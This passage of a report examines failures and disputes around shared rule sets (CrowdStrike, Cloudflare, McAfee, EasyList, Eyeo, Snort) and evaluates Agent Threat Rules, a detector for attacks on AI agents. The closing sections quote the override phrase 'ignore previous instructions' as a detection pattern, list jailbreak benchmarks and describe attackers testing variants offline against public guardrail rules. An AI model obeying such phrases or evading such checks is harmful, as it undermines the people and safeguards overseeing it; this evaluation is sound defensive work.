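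CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024 was much larger. The company's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, and receives new detection rules several times between software releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the following sequence:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for rules about the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
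2. CrowdStrike tested the template with rules that accepted anything in the 21st field. The first rules it sent to customers did the same, so the sensor never had to inspect the missing value.
3. On 19 July, the company released two more rules. One required the 21st field to match a specific pattern.
4. A validation program compared the new rules with the template's definition. Since the definition also had 21 fields, the rules passed.
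5. When Windows next reported activity of this kind, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and the whole machine crashed.

The sensor crashed before it could classify anything, so this was not a false positive. The rule might have been accurate. Measuring its precision without loading it would not have revealed the problem, but loading it on a single Windows PC very probably would have. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with one sample rule and relied on the validation program to check later ones.

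CrowdStrike's update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Ten days later, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again. It corrected the number of values and stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every new rule, releasing rules in stages, and letting customers choose when and where to install them.

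A Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025 began when engineers tried to switch some rules off. They had been gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal tool for testing rules couldn't handle the larger size, so the engineers decided to disable it, using a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

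The engineers followed a standard procedure for disabling rules but had never used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. An old programming error then made many servers return error pages. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Another rapid change had caused an outage of more than two hours on 18 November, and the company hadn't finished the safeguards it promised afterwards. Two weeks after the December failure, Cloudflare (2025) gave this work priority over everything else under a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small".

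### Staged release and the way back

| Incident | Fault | What the tests missed | What remained after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | False positive | The match on Windows XP | PCs that staff had to repair |
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Runaway pattern | Processor use | No lasting damage reported |
| Microsoft, 2023 | False positive | Microsoft didn't explain | Missing shortcuts |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Crash while reading a rule | Rules that used the 21st field | PCs that had crashed |
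| Cloudflare, 2025 | Error while disabling a rule | The off switch on this type of rule | No lasting damage reported |

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had stricter release procedures for software than for rules. New Cloudflare software went first to a location that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, and then to three test locations before the rest of the network. Rules skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond quickly to attacks. CrowdStrike sent each new version of its sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, but not each new rule file. It described rule files as "configuration data", though a rule changes what the software does, and a bad one can stop it from working.

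Slower release leaves customers unprotected against a new attack while they wait. At the monitoring company that Vermeer and colleagues studied, rules contributed to the most incidents soon after their release. Cloudflare responded in 2019 by releasing rules in stages by default and keeping instant release for active attacks. This policy would have been enough in July 2019, since the rule that caused the outage was not urgent.

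A small pilot group can catch a severe fault if it contains the right machines. The chance that a random group includes at least one affected machine is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for the errors of a growing rule set, where *p* is now the share of machines affected and *n* is the size of the group. If a fault affects 0.5% of machines, a group of 100 has a 39% chance of including one, and a maintainer would need about 600 for a 95% chance. But at the company that lost at least 60% of its PCs to McAfee's update, three randomly chosen PCs would have had about a 94% chance. A consumer with unusual settings can therefore learn more from testing an update on a few of its own machines than from a much larger trial elsewhere. Some McAfee customers already tested updates on their own machines, and one told the SANS Internet Storm Center that his organisation had escaped the faulty file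 by trying each update on a pilot group first.

Staged release works best for faults that people notice at once. It would do little about most of EasyList's false positives, which usually went unreported for more than a month. It also does not help if every stage fails to expose the same fault, as happened with CrowdStrike's early rules, which accepted anything in the 21st field.

Withdrawing a rule also doesn't undo its effects. A guardrail that refuses a harmless tool call can usually allow it once the rule is corrected, but one that deletes a skill needs a way to restore it. Agent rule sets that update automatically need a way to recover that doesn't depend on the agent or the guardrail, because a bad rule could stop either of them.

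Designers must also decide what happens when the rule software itself fails. Cloudflare plans to make more of its systems "fail open", which means going back to an earlier configuration or letting traffic through unchecked. For a website, this is often better than showing every visitor an error page, but the owner of an agent that can delete a database may prefer to stop all tool calls until the guardrail works again.

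### How often updates fail

Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how often updates go wrong, because updates that work rarely get a report. Graham-Cumming writes that Cloudflare had handled 476 changes to its firewall rules in the 60 days before his report, and hadn't had a global outage for six years. At that pace, it would have made about 17,000 rule changes in those six years without a global outage. The real number was probably lower, since the company had been much smaller at first. The estimate also leaves out false positives and other faults that affected only a few sites.

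McAfee's record looks worse. CRN's *McAfee Releases Flawed Patch* describes a faulty signature file from 2006, and IEEE Spectrum mentions another failure in 2008. In July 2009, a faulty signature file crashed PCs with an old version of McAfee's scanner, according to Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009). Including the 2010 failure, that makes four serious failures in about four years, or roughly one in every 400 updates, assuming one update a day. This is a minimum, because it counts only failures bad enough to make the news. Andrew Plato, a security consultant, told CRN that signatures causing false positives came out "all the time".

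The selection affects the apparent causes of incidents as well as their apparent frequency. Every faulty update that reaches customers has passed its tests, so "the tests missed it" will appear in every report, however good the tests are. If staged release stops a bad rule at the first stage, the public never hears of it. The best evidence here that staging works is Graham-Cumming's remark that Cloudflare's employee-only location frequently catches problems. To measure the benefit, a company would have to publish how many faults it caught at each stage and how many it missed.

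### Lists that outlived their maintainers

A rule set can also fail because its maintainers stop work and its users don't notice. Thomas Jensen created the Open Relay Database (ORDB) in 2001. It listed mail servers that would forward messages from anyone, which spammers often exploited. A mail server receiving a message could check whether the sending server was on the list and reject the message if it was.

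ORDB closed on 18 December 2006. The maintainers wrote in a farewell, quoted in *Status of relays.ordb.org* (2007), that the volunteers had become busy with other things and that the method no longer worked well because spammers had changed tactics. But many mail servers kept querying it. For about 15 months the queries timed out and the servers accepted the mail, so their administrators had little reason to notice a problem.

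On 25 March 2008, ORDB began to answer every query as if the sender were on its blocklist. Any mail server that still relied on it rejected all incoming mail. Siles (2008), in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*, noted that many spam filters used ORDB by default, so some administrators may never have chosen it. The rejection notice said that ORDB had closed and should be removed from the mail server, but it went to the senders, who couldn't change the setting. Novell, a software company, had to tell its email customers to remove ORDB from their filters (Micro Focus support notice, *ORDB Returns False Positives on All Incoming Mail*, 2008).

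Siles wasn't sure why ORDB had answered every query as listed after it closed. *Help, we're listed on ORDB!* (2008) attributes it to the volume of unwanted queries, which closed lists can reduce only by forcing people to stop querying them. The owner of OsiruSoft, another closed blocklist that did this, gave the same reason: "No response means that the problem gets ignored." Owens (2001) had already passed on a warning that anyone still using a list called ORBS could expect random mail rejections.

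A closed list therefore lets everything through at first, and may later block everything. Whoever controls its address can decide which, even with no connection to the original maintainers. A consumer can avoid both outcomes by raising an alarm when a rule set hasn't changed for some time and dropping it if nobody responds. McAfee built a similar limit into its emergency signature files. According to company support pages that a reader quoted on Krebs on Security, the files disabled themselves after a fixed period, which one page gave as 14 days and another as 30.

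EasyList's servers ran into trouble in October 2022, apparently because of unmaintained browsers that used the list, although the list itself had active maintainers. AdGuard's *EasyList is in trouble and so are many ad blockers* reports that daily traffic rose from a couple of terabytes to 10 or 20 times as much, mostly from Android phones in India. AdGuard, which makes an ad blocker and had faced similar traffic a year earlier, suspected several browsers based on the same seemingly abandoned project. These browsers downloaded the list every time they started, when once every few days would have been enough.

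Cloudflare, which delivered EasyList to users, slowed the downloads because the traffic exceeded what EasyList's plan allowed. Many ad blockers then couldn't get updates. The volunteers couldn't afford Cloudflare's enterprise plan, and moving the list to a new address would have disrupted hundreds of other projects that used it. AdGuard reported on 21 October that Cloudflare had eventually solved the problem. AdGuard's own users hadn't depended on EasyList's servers, because the company hosts its own copies of the lists. This also protects the maintainer from excess traffic, but corrections reach users only after the company refreshes its copy.

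### Criminals who test before they attack

In May 2025, police shut down AVCheck, a website where criminals could check which antivirus products would detect their malware. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest services of its kind. Dutch investigators worked with American and Finnish authorities and set up a fake login page to confront and warn users. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, dates the seizure of four domains and their server to 27 May. The sites also offered to disguise malware to make it harder for antivirus products to detect. Undercover officers had bought services from the sites, and investigators linked email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups.

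Criminals probably paid for these services because signatures sometimes blocked their malware. But the services let them keep changing a program until the products they cared about no longer detected it, and only then send it to victims. Antivirus tests that use malware already in circulation can therefore overstate how well a product will detect the next attack.

Keeping signatures secret doesn't stop criminals from testing malware against them, because they only need to see whether the product flags the file. The Dutch police, who worked with antivirus companies on the case, explained that services like AVCheck abuse legitimate antivirus software. Neither authority gave figures on how often tested malware escaped detection or whether detection improved after the seizure.

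Attackers who target AI agents may not need such a service. If an agent's guardrail uses a public rule set, they can test against the same rules on their own computers, where neither the maintainer nor the police can see the tests. A maintainer that keeps some checks on its own servers can at least watch for someone submitting one variation after another, but agents would then depend on those servers for every call they need to check.

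## The record of disputes over who decides what is listed

Many of the people blocked by shared rules run ordinary businesses, and they object openly in forums and in court. Most of what we know about these disputes comes from the parties themselves, who often agree on what happened but disagree about who was to blame. For each dispute, it helps to ask who could add a rule, who could object to it, and who could leave with a copy of the rule set.

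### A small website against a shared list

NoScript is a Firefox extension that stops web pages from running scripts. Its author, Giorgio Maone, funded it partly through adverts on his own websites. Wladimir Palant, who then developed Adblock Plus, was unhappy that these sites had for years used a trick to stop it from working on them. In *Attention NoScript users*, Palant (2009) writes that he suggested a filter against the adverts on Maone's sites, and that EasyList added one in mid-April 2009.

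For about two weeks, Maone kept changing his sites to get the adverts through, and EasyList's maintainer, Ares2, kept responding with new filters. *Latest NoScript version (1.9.2) breaks Adblock Plus* (Baxter, 2009), a discussion on NoScript's forum, quotes twelve of the later filters, which blocked nearly all scripts on Maone's sites. Ares2 acknowledged that they were "very restrictive" but said they were temporary. *The Firefox extension war* (Edge, 2009) reports that visitors could no longer see the links for downloading NoScript.

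Maone then released a version of NoScript that disabled parts of Adblock Plus without telling users. After Palant complained, Maone replaced this code with a list of exceptions for his sites, which NoScript added to Adblock Plus without asking. Users could switch the list off but couldn't delete it, and it stayed even if they removed NoScript. A later release, out by 2 May, removed the list. Claburn (2009), in *NoScript Developer Apologizes For Meddling With AdBlock*, quotes Maone's apology of 4 May for "betraying the trust of many, many people". Maone still denied that he had disguised the code.

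Palant said the first filters had broken nothing and that the damage came from Maone's attempts to get around them. Baxter, a NoScript supporter, thought filters as broad as the later ones were bound to break the sites, and called this reckless. Both could be right, because the broad filters came only after the first, narrower ones had failed.

It is less clear who made the decision. Baxter recalls that Palant had proposed the filter a year earlier to Rick Petnel, EasyList's founder, who at first resisted targeting such a small site. Petnel died in April 2009, so we don't have his version. *Mozilla ponders policy change after Firefox extension battle* (2009) quotes a report by Ars Technica that Palant had "instructed" Ares2 to add the filter, but Palant himself used the word "suggested". Maone had assumed that Ares2 was acting alone, and learned of Palant's part only from Palant's post of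 1 May. A listed party may not know whom it has to persuade, because a consumer of a list can influence it without officially maintaining it.

EasyList's decisions also affected Maone more than most site owners. He estimated from his server logs that at least 80% of his visitors used EasyList, whereas its users were a small minority on most large sites. Another participant in the discussion recalled that Petnel had once removed filters for the video site Hulu because Hulu made people who blocked its adverts wait 30 seconds. If that is accurate, a popular site could get its filters removed by making blocking annoying enough, but a small site had little chance of doing so.

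Palant could complain to Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had written rules for extensions. He credits Mozilla's add-ons site with pushing Maone to back down. Mozilla had not reviewed NoScript's updates beforehand because it treated established extensions as trusted. Edge presumes that Mozilla hadn't reviewed EasyList's filters either. Maone could complain about those filters only to the people who had written them.

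### Paying for an exception

Palant published criteria for acceptable adverts in May 2011, and that August he and Till Faida founded a company, Eyeo, to make Adblock Plus more financially stable. By the end of the year, Adblock Plus was loading a second list by default alongside EasyList, containing exception rules for adverts that Eyeo has approved. An approved advert can't have animation or sound or interrupt the text, and it must carry a label. Users can turn the exceptions off.

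Eyeo confirmed that some companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, paid to be on its list of exceptions. Critics saw a conflict of interest in a company that blocks adverts earning money by letting some through, and some publishers called it extortion. Eyeo's chief investor had also founded Sedo, which shows adverts on unused web addresses and had an exception before the list's release. Eyeo replied that the fees sustained the programme, that about 90% of the companies on the list paid nothing, and that those who paid had to meet the same criteria.

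*Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* (Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) studied 988 versions of Adblock Plus's list of acceptable-ad exceptions, which grew from 9 filters in 2011 to 5,936 in April 2015. The study also visited the home pages of the 5,000 most popular sites with a version of Adblock Plus that recorded every match. At least one exception applied on 59% of the sites, although the list named only 316 of them, or about 6%. Most of the difference came from 156 exceptions that could apply on any site. A publisher or user who searched the list for site names would therefore have greatly underestimated its reach.

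The 59% is not the share of sites that showed approved adverts. The most common exception, which applied on 1,559 sites, allowed advertisers to measure whether an advert had led to a purchase or another action. Another, which applied on 1,282 sites, only allowed fonts, scripts and similar files that EasyList wasn't blocking anyway. But the researchers' program looked only at home pages and ran no searches, so it would have missed adverts next to search results. The exceptions also covered about 2.7 million unused web addresses that exist mainly to show adverts.

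Eyeo usually reached a private agreement with a company, added the exception, and then invited comments in a public forum, so users could object only after the change had taken effect. Walls and colleagues found 61 cases in which Eyeo had added exceptions without a forum post, marking them in the list only with codes such as "A1". These exceptions benefited large companies such as Walmart and Time Warner Cable, and one allowed Google's search adverts on nearly every site. The researchers could find them because Eyeo published the list's complete history, although it didn't include who had paid or how much.

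They also asked 305 people to rate 15 approved adverts on eight sites against Eyeo's criteria. Opinions varied widely, but 73% agreed that one Google advert grabbed their attention, which Eyeo's criteria discourage. Almost 90% said that adverts in a grid of article links on ViralNova weren't clearly distinct from the articles, although the criteria require this. The survey shows that public criteria don't guarantee consistent decisions. It doesn't show how often Eyeo approved adverts that its own users would reject, because the adverts weren't a random sample and only half of the respondents had ever used an ad blocker.

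Walls and colleagues largely agreed with the criteria but recommended that Eyeo change its process by disclosing who paid, explaining every change, avoiding exceptions that apply everywhere, and showing users which items an exception had let through. They also found 35 duplicate filters and at least 8 that had apparently been cut off at a maximum length, so the list had the usual maintenance problems despite paid listing.

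### What German courts have decided

German publishers and broadcasters sued Eyeo repeatedly. The courts mostly accepted ad blocking itself, but in June 2016 Eyeo partly lost to Axel Springer, a large publisher, when the appeal court in Cologne ruled that charging for exceptions was unlawful (Meyer, 2016, *Major Ad-Blocker Suffers Defeat Over Business Model*).

On 19 April 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that part of the ruling and dismissed Springer's claim, according to DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* (2018). The court held that offering an ad blocker isn't unfair competition, even if the company sells exceptions to advertisers (Morrison & Foerster, *German Federal Court*). Brüß (2018), in *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal*, explains that the judges thought the ad blocker interfered only indirectly with Springer's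 business. They also didn't think Eyeo's offer significantly impaired a large news publisher's freedom of choice. CMS (2018), the law firm that represented Eyeo, presented the ruling as a complete success.

On 8 October 2019, in a case brought by other media companies, the court confirmed that Eyeo hadn't broken the law on unfair competition but sent the question of market power back to the appeal court in Munich. Under the test described in *Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law* (Henrich, 2020), Eyeo would hold a dominant position if websites had no other commercially viable way to reach its ad blocker's users. The Munich court would then have to weigh everyone's interests, and might still find the business model unlawful. Under this test, a maintainer's power depends more on whether a listed party can reach the same users some other way than on the length of the list.

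After losing in 2018, Springer turned to copyright law, as heise online's *Copyright* recounts. A browser stores a web page's code in memory and builds temporary data structures from it that determine what appears on the screen. An ad blocker changes these structures so that the browser doesn't fetch an advert or doesn't display it. Springer argued that its web pages were computer programs and that Adblock Plus was altering them without permission.

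The regional court in Hamburg dismissed the claim in January 2022, and the appeal court there did the same in August 2023. The appeal judges assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected the pages as programs. They held that the ad blocker only affected how the programs ran and left the programs unchanged.

The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) partly overturned this decision on 31 July 2025 in *Werbeblocker IV*. The court accepted that judges may assume protection in this way, but only if they specify exactly what they assume to be protected, which the Hamburg judges hadn't done. The Hamburg judges had also contradicted themselves by finding both that the ad blocker merely affected how the program ran and that it overwrote commands and changed code. And they hadn't addressed Springer's argument that browsers run on an intermediate form of code, which copyright might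 also protect.

The court sent the case back to Hamburg without ruling that ad blocking infringes copyright. The judges there must first establish whether any protected code is involved and whether the ad blocker alters it. If it does, they must consider whether Springer holds the exclusive rights, whether it consented, whether the law allows the change without consent, and whether Eyeo is responsible. FSFE (2025), which campaigns for free software, sees the lawsuit as a threat to users' freedom to decide what they receive.

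The case also involved a false positive, a faulty blocklist entry that hid some editorial content on one of Springer's sites in 2016. Springer asked for an order against this as well as against the blocking of adverts. The Hamburg appeal court thought the difference between hiding adverts and hiding articles was not relevant to the copyright claim.

Springer sued Eyeo and its former managing directors, not the volunteers who write the filters. Under EasyList's published policy, responsibility remains with the list's authors and not with extensions or browsers, but this doesn't prevent anyone from suing the company that distributes the list. The Munich court noted that Adblock Plus can't block anything without a filter list and comes with EasyList Germany preselected (OLG München, 2017). A company that supplies an AI guardrail with someone else's rules switched on by default may likewise have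 to defend rules it didn't write.

### A copyright notice about one domain

Admiral sells software that detects ad blockers and helps publishers ask visitors to turn them off. According to Plagiarism Today, which takes the dates from Admiral, EasyList added one of the company's domains, functionalclam.com, on 9 July 2017. About nine days later, a new account called "dmcahelper" commented on GitHub, the site that hosts EasyList's files, asking for the domain to be removed. Admiral later confirmed that the account was its own.

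On 1 August, Admiral sent GitHub a notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Admiral (2017) argues that the domain is part of a system for controlling access to copyrighted articles and that blocking it unlawfully circumvents the system. The company asked only for the removal of that domain and stressed that GitHub didn't need to take down the whole list. GitHub passed the notice on to EasyList, whose maintainers removed the domain on 10 August, the date given in IBTimes UK's *Ad blocking 'under attack' after DMCA notice used to unfilter website domain*.

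AdGuard's *Ad blocking is under attack* warned that advertisers could use the same method to force people to see adverts. Admiral replied that the domain didn't deliver adverts and said it had raised the matter with EasyList several times over the previous year. In a statement quoted by AdGuard, the maintainers said they complied because they felt they had no choice if they wanted to protect their repository, and because the domain should come off the list even without a legal notice if it served only to warn people about their ad blockers.

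It is doubtful that the law required the maintainers to remove the domain name. Techdirt's *How The DMCA's Digital Locks Provision Allowed A Company To Delete A URL from ad-blocking lists* explains that the usual procedure for DMCA notices covers copies of protected works. Admiral relied on a different section, which prohibits tools for getting around access controls and doesn't set out such a strict procedure. GitHub handled the notice much as it would an ordinary one and gave the project a chance to respond before taking anything down. Techdirt considered Admiral's theory possible but was not convinced that a domain name in a text file counts as a prohibited tool. The maintainers complied, so no court had to decide whether it does.

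The threat probably affected more than one filter. The maintainers said in 2017 that they had greatly limited new filters against anti-adblock messages "due to issues like this". EasyList's current policy still restricts such filters, "for legal reasons", to a few kinds of website, such as adult and file-sharing sites, and to sites already in the list. A volunteer project may give up a whole category of rules because it can't afford to find out whether they are legal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did offer the maintainers help the day after the removal.

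### How to appeal to EasyList

A company or site owner who objects to a filter can contact EasyList by email, in its forum or on GitHub. The published procedure is short:

1. Check whether the list's policy covers the blocked content.
2. Identify the specific filter, or the change that added it.
3. Explain why it shouldn't be in the list.

The maintainers won't remove a filter because a company promises to behave well or points to its own policy, since either could change. They are very unlikely to make an exception for content that the list's policy covers, because others could then demand the same. The list's policy includes the warning "No, we don't want talk," and once the maintainers have refused a request, they ignore further arguments and flag the sender's email.

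The small team that adds filters also hears the appeals. The policy doesn't mention an independent reviewer, a deadline, or what happens if a maintainer has a personal interest in the outcome, and it doesn't report how many appeals succeed. When an ad company keeps switching domains to evade the list, the maintainers may block its new domains without warning, and they publish their evidence only in some cases.

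This policy is harsh, but volunteers can't negotiate with every advertiser, and strictness gives them less reason to favour a rich or persistent company. They also invite reports of broken websites, and in Alrizah and colleagues' data, they usually fixed such errors within a few days of a report. The procedure seems to work better for a site owner whose site has broken than for one who disagrees with the policy.

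In *Ad blockers are part of the problem*, Hunt describes a complaint about what EasyList should block. Ad blockers were hiding a sponsor's message on his website, and he assumed that a filter had accidentally matched the word "sponsor" in the page's code. He changed the wording and the message reappeared, but it soon vanished again, which convinced him that EasyList was blocking it on purpose. Hunt thought this was unreasonable. Under EasyList's current policy, blocking the message would be correct, because the exemption for a site's self-promotion doesn't cover anything a third party pays for. Testing whether the filter matched its target couldn't settle this disagreement.

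### When the maintainer is a competitor

Enigma Software sells SpyHunter, a malware removal program, and competes with the security company Malwarebytes. In October 2016, Malwarebytes revised its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its software began flagging SpyHunter and another Enigma product. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had done this to harm a competitor. Malwarebytes relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects American companies that help users block material they consider obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

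A district court dismissed the case in November 2017, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived it on 12 September 2019. The judges held, by two votes to one, that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2020. The district court then dismissed it again on other grounds, and the Ninth Circuit revived much of it on 2 June 2023. The judges held that a security company that calls a competitor's program "malicious" and a "threat" is making a factual claim that can be false, not just giving an opinion.

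A company can therefore sue over such a label, at least in the states the Ninth Circuit covers. Judges have to assume at this stage of a case that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judges in Enigma's two appeals didn't decide whether the labels were accurate or why Malwarebytes had applied them.

Supporters of Malwarebytes warned that makers of unwanted software would use the 2019 ruling to threaten security companies, which might then flag less unwanted software. Enigma's supporters could answer that full immunity would let any security company remove its rivals' products from customers' computers. A maintainer can reduce both risks by publishing its criteria and keeping the evidence for each label, especially if it also sells a competing product.

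### Who pays for new rules

Writing and testing rules takes work, and people who use the rules for free may be competing with those who wrote them. Snort's rules came under the same open licence as the program until March 2005, when Sourcefire, the company founded by Snort's author, introduced a separate licence for new rules from its own researchers. Paying subscribers received these rules immediately, registered users received them five days later, and everyone else had to wait for the next release of Snort. The licence also prevented other companies from selling the rules without Sourcefire's permission.

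Sourcefire argued that competitors were building products on its rules without contributing to their cost. Some users objected that the company was closing off a project that volunteers had contributed to for years. The volunteers' rules and Sourcefire's older ones remained under the open licence, so anyone could copy them and leave the project, but the copy would gradually go out of date.

The wait for registered users later grew from 5 days to 30. A delay is a clever way to charge for rules because it costs the company little and gives customers who need protection against new attacks a strong reason to pay, but it leaves those who can't pay without that protection for a month.

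Volunteers were already publishing their own Snort rules under the name Bleeding Snort, which gave users dissatisfied with Sourcefire's licence an alternative. The project eventually became Emerging Threats, and the security company Proofpoint bought it in 2015. It still offers a free rule set that anyone may copy, but it also came to need paying customers, to whom it sells the larger Pro set.

Some newer security companies were using VirusTotal to see what other companies' scanners had detected, without contributing a scanner of their own. On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal announced that security companies would receive these results only if they added their own scanner to its public site. New scanners also needed a certification or favourable reviews from independent testers.

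The established antivirus companies had good reason to welcome the rule, because their work was helping competitors who contributed nothing in return. But contributing takes effort, and it also lets anyone test files against the new engine. The rule also couldn't ensure that a new contributor reached its verdicts independently of the others.

### Copied verdicts

In 2009, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested its suspicion that some competitors were copying its verdicts. It created 20 harmless files, made its own product flag ten of them as malware, and submitted all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the same ten files. Kaspersky described the test publicly in early 2010 and concluded that these companies had relied on its verdicts without properly checking the files.

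This is stronger evidence of copying than the similar timing that Zhu and colleagues later observed, because other companies had no good reason to flag the files. However, Kaspersky designed the test and reported the results itself, and ten files are too few to show how common the practice was.

On 14 August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had gone much further. They said the company had for years secretly used doctored files to trick competitors into treating important harmless files as malware, so that the competitors' products would delete or disable files on customers' computers. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. Kaspersky denied ever running such a secret campaign and pointed out that it had made its earlier experiment public. Executives at the three companies had previously told Reuters that someone had tried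 to cause false positives in their products, but they didn't identify Kaspersky as the source.

The allegations remain disputed. Whether or not they are true, if maintainers automatically copy one another's verdicts, anyone who gets a false verdict into one product may be able to spread it to many. Whoever made the harmless file would then have to complain to every company separately, and some might cite the others' verdicts as confirmation. A maintainer that imports a verdict should record its source, so that it can withdraw the verdict if the source does.

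### Leaving with a copy

| Rule set | Who can add a rule | Who can object | Who can leave with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyList | Its editors | Anyone, to the same editors | Anyone, under an open licence |
| Acceptable Ads, as of 2015 | Eyeo | Users, in a forum after most changes | Anyone could download the list and its history |
| Malwarebytes | The company | The program's maker, to the company or a court | Nobody outside the company |
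| Sourcefire's Snort rules after 2005 | The company's researchers | Users, to the company | Users, but they couldn't freely republish new rules |
| VirusTotal's verdicts | Each antivirus company, for its own engine | The file's author, to each company | Nobody gets the rules behind the verdicts |

EasyList is available under two open licences, the GNU General Public License and a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and the same terms for any adapted version. Anyone who dislikes the maintainers' decisions can publish a different version without asking them, which limits what the maintainers can impose on those who use the list. AdGuard already hosts its own copies and could remove a filter from them. Individual users can also restore a deleted filter, and several Techdirt readers commented that they would block Admiral's domain themselves.

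The right to copy a list helps a listed party much less. In 2017, Admiral could have published a copy of EasyList with its own domain removed, but nobody's ad blocker would have switched to it. Adblock Plus loads EasyList by default, and Palant remarked during the NoScript dispute that most of his users never opened the settings. The developer of an agent skill would be in the same position if a popular guardrail blocked the skill by mistake. An open licence would let any company running the guardrail delete the rule, but the developer would still have to persuade the maintainer or each of those companies.

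## Controlled tests of rule sets written for AI agents

Rule sets for AI agents are too new to have a history like EasyList's, but their developers and outside researchers can test them on labelled collections of attacks and harmless material. Agent Threat Rules (ATR), whose false-positive rates of 9% and 0.24% illustrated the base-rate problem earlier, publishes unusually detailed results. It models its format on YARA and on Sigma, a shared format for rules that search security logs. Version 3.5.0, from June 2026, has 652 rules, about a third of which target prompt injection.

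Each ATR rule is a small text file with a pattern, a severity, the kind of material to check and some test cases. The sample rule in the project's README looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Its tests include an attack that contains the phrase, which the rule must match, and a harmless request to ignore a typo in a previous message, which it must not match. An experimental rule needs at least one test of each kind, and a stable rule needs at least five.

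These tests can expose a badly written pattern, but they are too few to measure how often a rule makes mistakes. A rule that wrongly flags 10% of harmless material has a 59% chance of passing five harmless tests, even if the tests are chosen at random.

ATR sorts its rules into three "lanes" according to how mature they are:

| Lane | Rules that run | Intended use | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
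| Enforce | Stable rules, with a second check | Automatic blocking | About 0.24% |
| Alert | Stable rules and rules on trial | Alerts for analysts | Not published |
| Hunt (default) | All except retired rules | Advice and testing | About 9% |

The rates come from about 65,000 harmless samples, so the enforce lane flagged roughly 160 of them and the hunt lane roughly 5,900. The enforce lane's lower rate is for patterns combined with a second check, which has to confirm each match by comparing embeddings, or numerical representations of a text's meaning. A company that copies only the patterns into its own software may not get this check.

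The enforce lane catches fewer attacks, according to the README, which doesn't give that lane's recall. The project tested individual collections in the hunt lane, so the recall figures below go with the 9% rate. Readers can't work out from them how many attacks a company would stop if it blocked automatically.

### Recall from 99% to zero

ATR's recall varies enormously from one collection to another. These are the larger public collections the project tested on 16 June 2026:

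| Collection | Samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team attempts | 4,957 | 99.1% |
| garak, jailbreaks found in the wild | 650 | 97.2% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 69.6% |
| PINT-format prompts, some of them harmless | 850 | 63.6% |
| garak, all families of attack | 3,475 | 38.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 6.0% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.8% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 2.1% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
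| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

garak is NVIDIA's tool for testing language models against known attacks, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. ATR's home page advertised "98.0% garak recall", a slightly earlier result for the 650 jailbreaks. A reader could easily take this for the result on all of garak, which is less than half as high. The README does explain the difference, and adds that the patterns deliberately leave out some families, such as attacks that hide text in unusual encodings.

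According to the README, PromptBench and PromptInject contain reworded attacks that patterns can't match. The rules caught nothing in either collection, although Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, says in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests.

The README gives a different reason for the low scores on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. These contain plain requests for harmful information, which a model should refuse by itself, while ATR is meant to detect attempts to override instructions. This is reasonable, but the 99.1% on Anthropic's collection is then puzzling, because people's attempts to get harmful answers from a model are also mostly plain requests. The README doesn't explain that score. The project may have selected a subset that suits its rules, or the rules may match something about how the transcripts are written,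 in which case they would also flag harmless transcripts.

Adding rules has changed these results little. PkgStats' *agent threat rules* lists an earlier release with 311 rules and 97.1% recall on garak's jailbreaks, almost the same recall as with 652 rules. When Help Net Security described the project, it had more than 400 rules and caught 38.5% of all garak attacks and 66.0% of HackAPrompt. The June figures are 38.3% and 69.6%. Most of the new rules must therefore overlap with older rules or address attacks that these collections don't contain.

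### Perfect precision, and tests the author has seen

ATR lists a precision of 100% for nearly every collection, but most of them contain only attacks. On those, any rule that flags something scores 100%, because there is no harmless text to flag by mistake. The README also lists 100% for PromptBench and PromptInject, where precision is undefined because the rules flagged nothing. It does say that the false-positive rate is undefined for all-attack collections and that the project records it as 0.

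Two collections include harmless material, and the figures for each are consistent with a single false alarm, among about 400 harmless prompts in PINT and in an internal set of 498 skills. But in the same lane, the rules flagged about 9% of the 65,000 harmless samples. The larger sample is the better guide to the false alarm rate, though the README doesn't describe its contents, and a company whose agents handle different material could see a much higher or lower rate.

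The funding page of Agent Threat Rules advertises "96.9% recall on 498 real attack samples". If this is the same set of 498 skills, only about 32 of them were malicious. With one false alarm, the 97.0% precision in the README implies 32 correct detections, and the README's 100% recall means that no malicious skills were missed. Catching 31 of 32 would give 96.9% recall, so the advertised figure probably comes from an earlier version that missed one.

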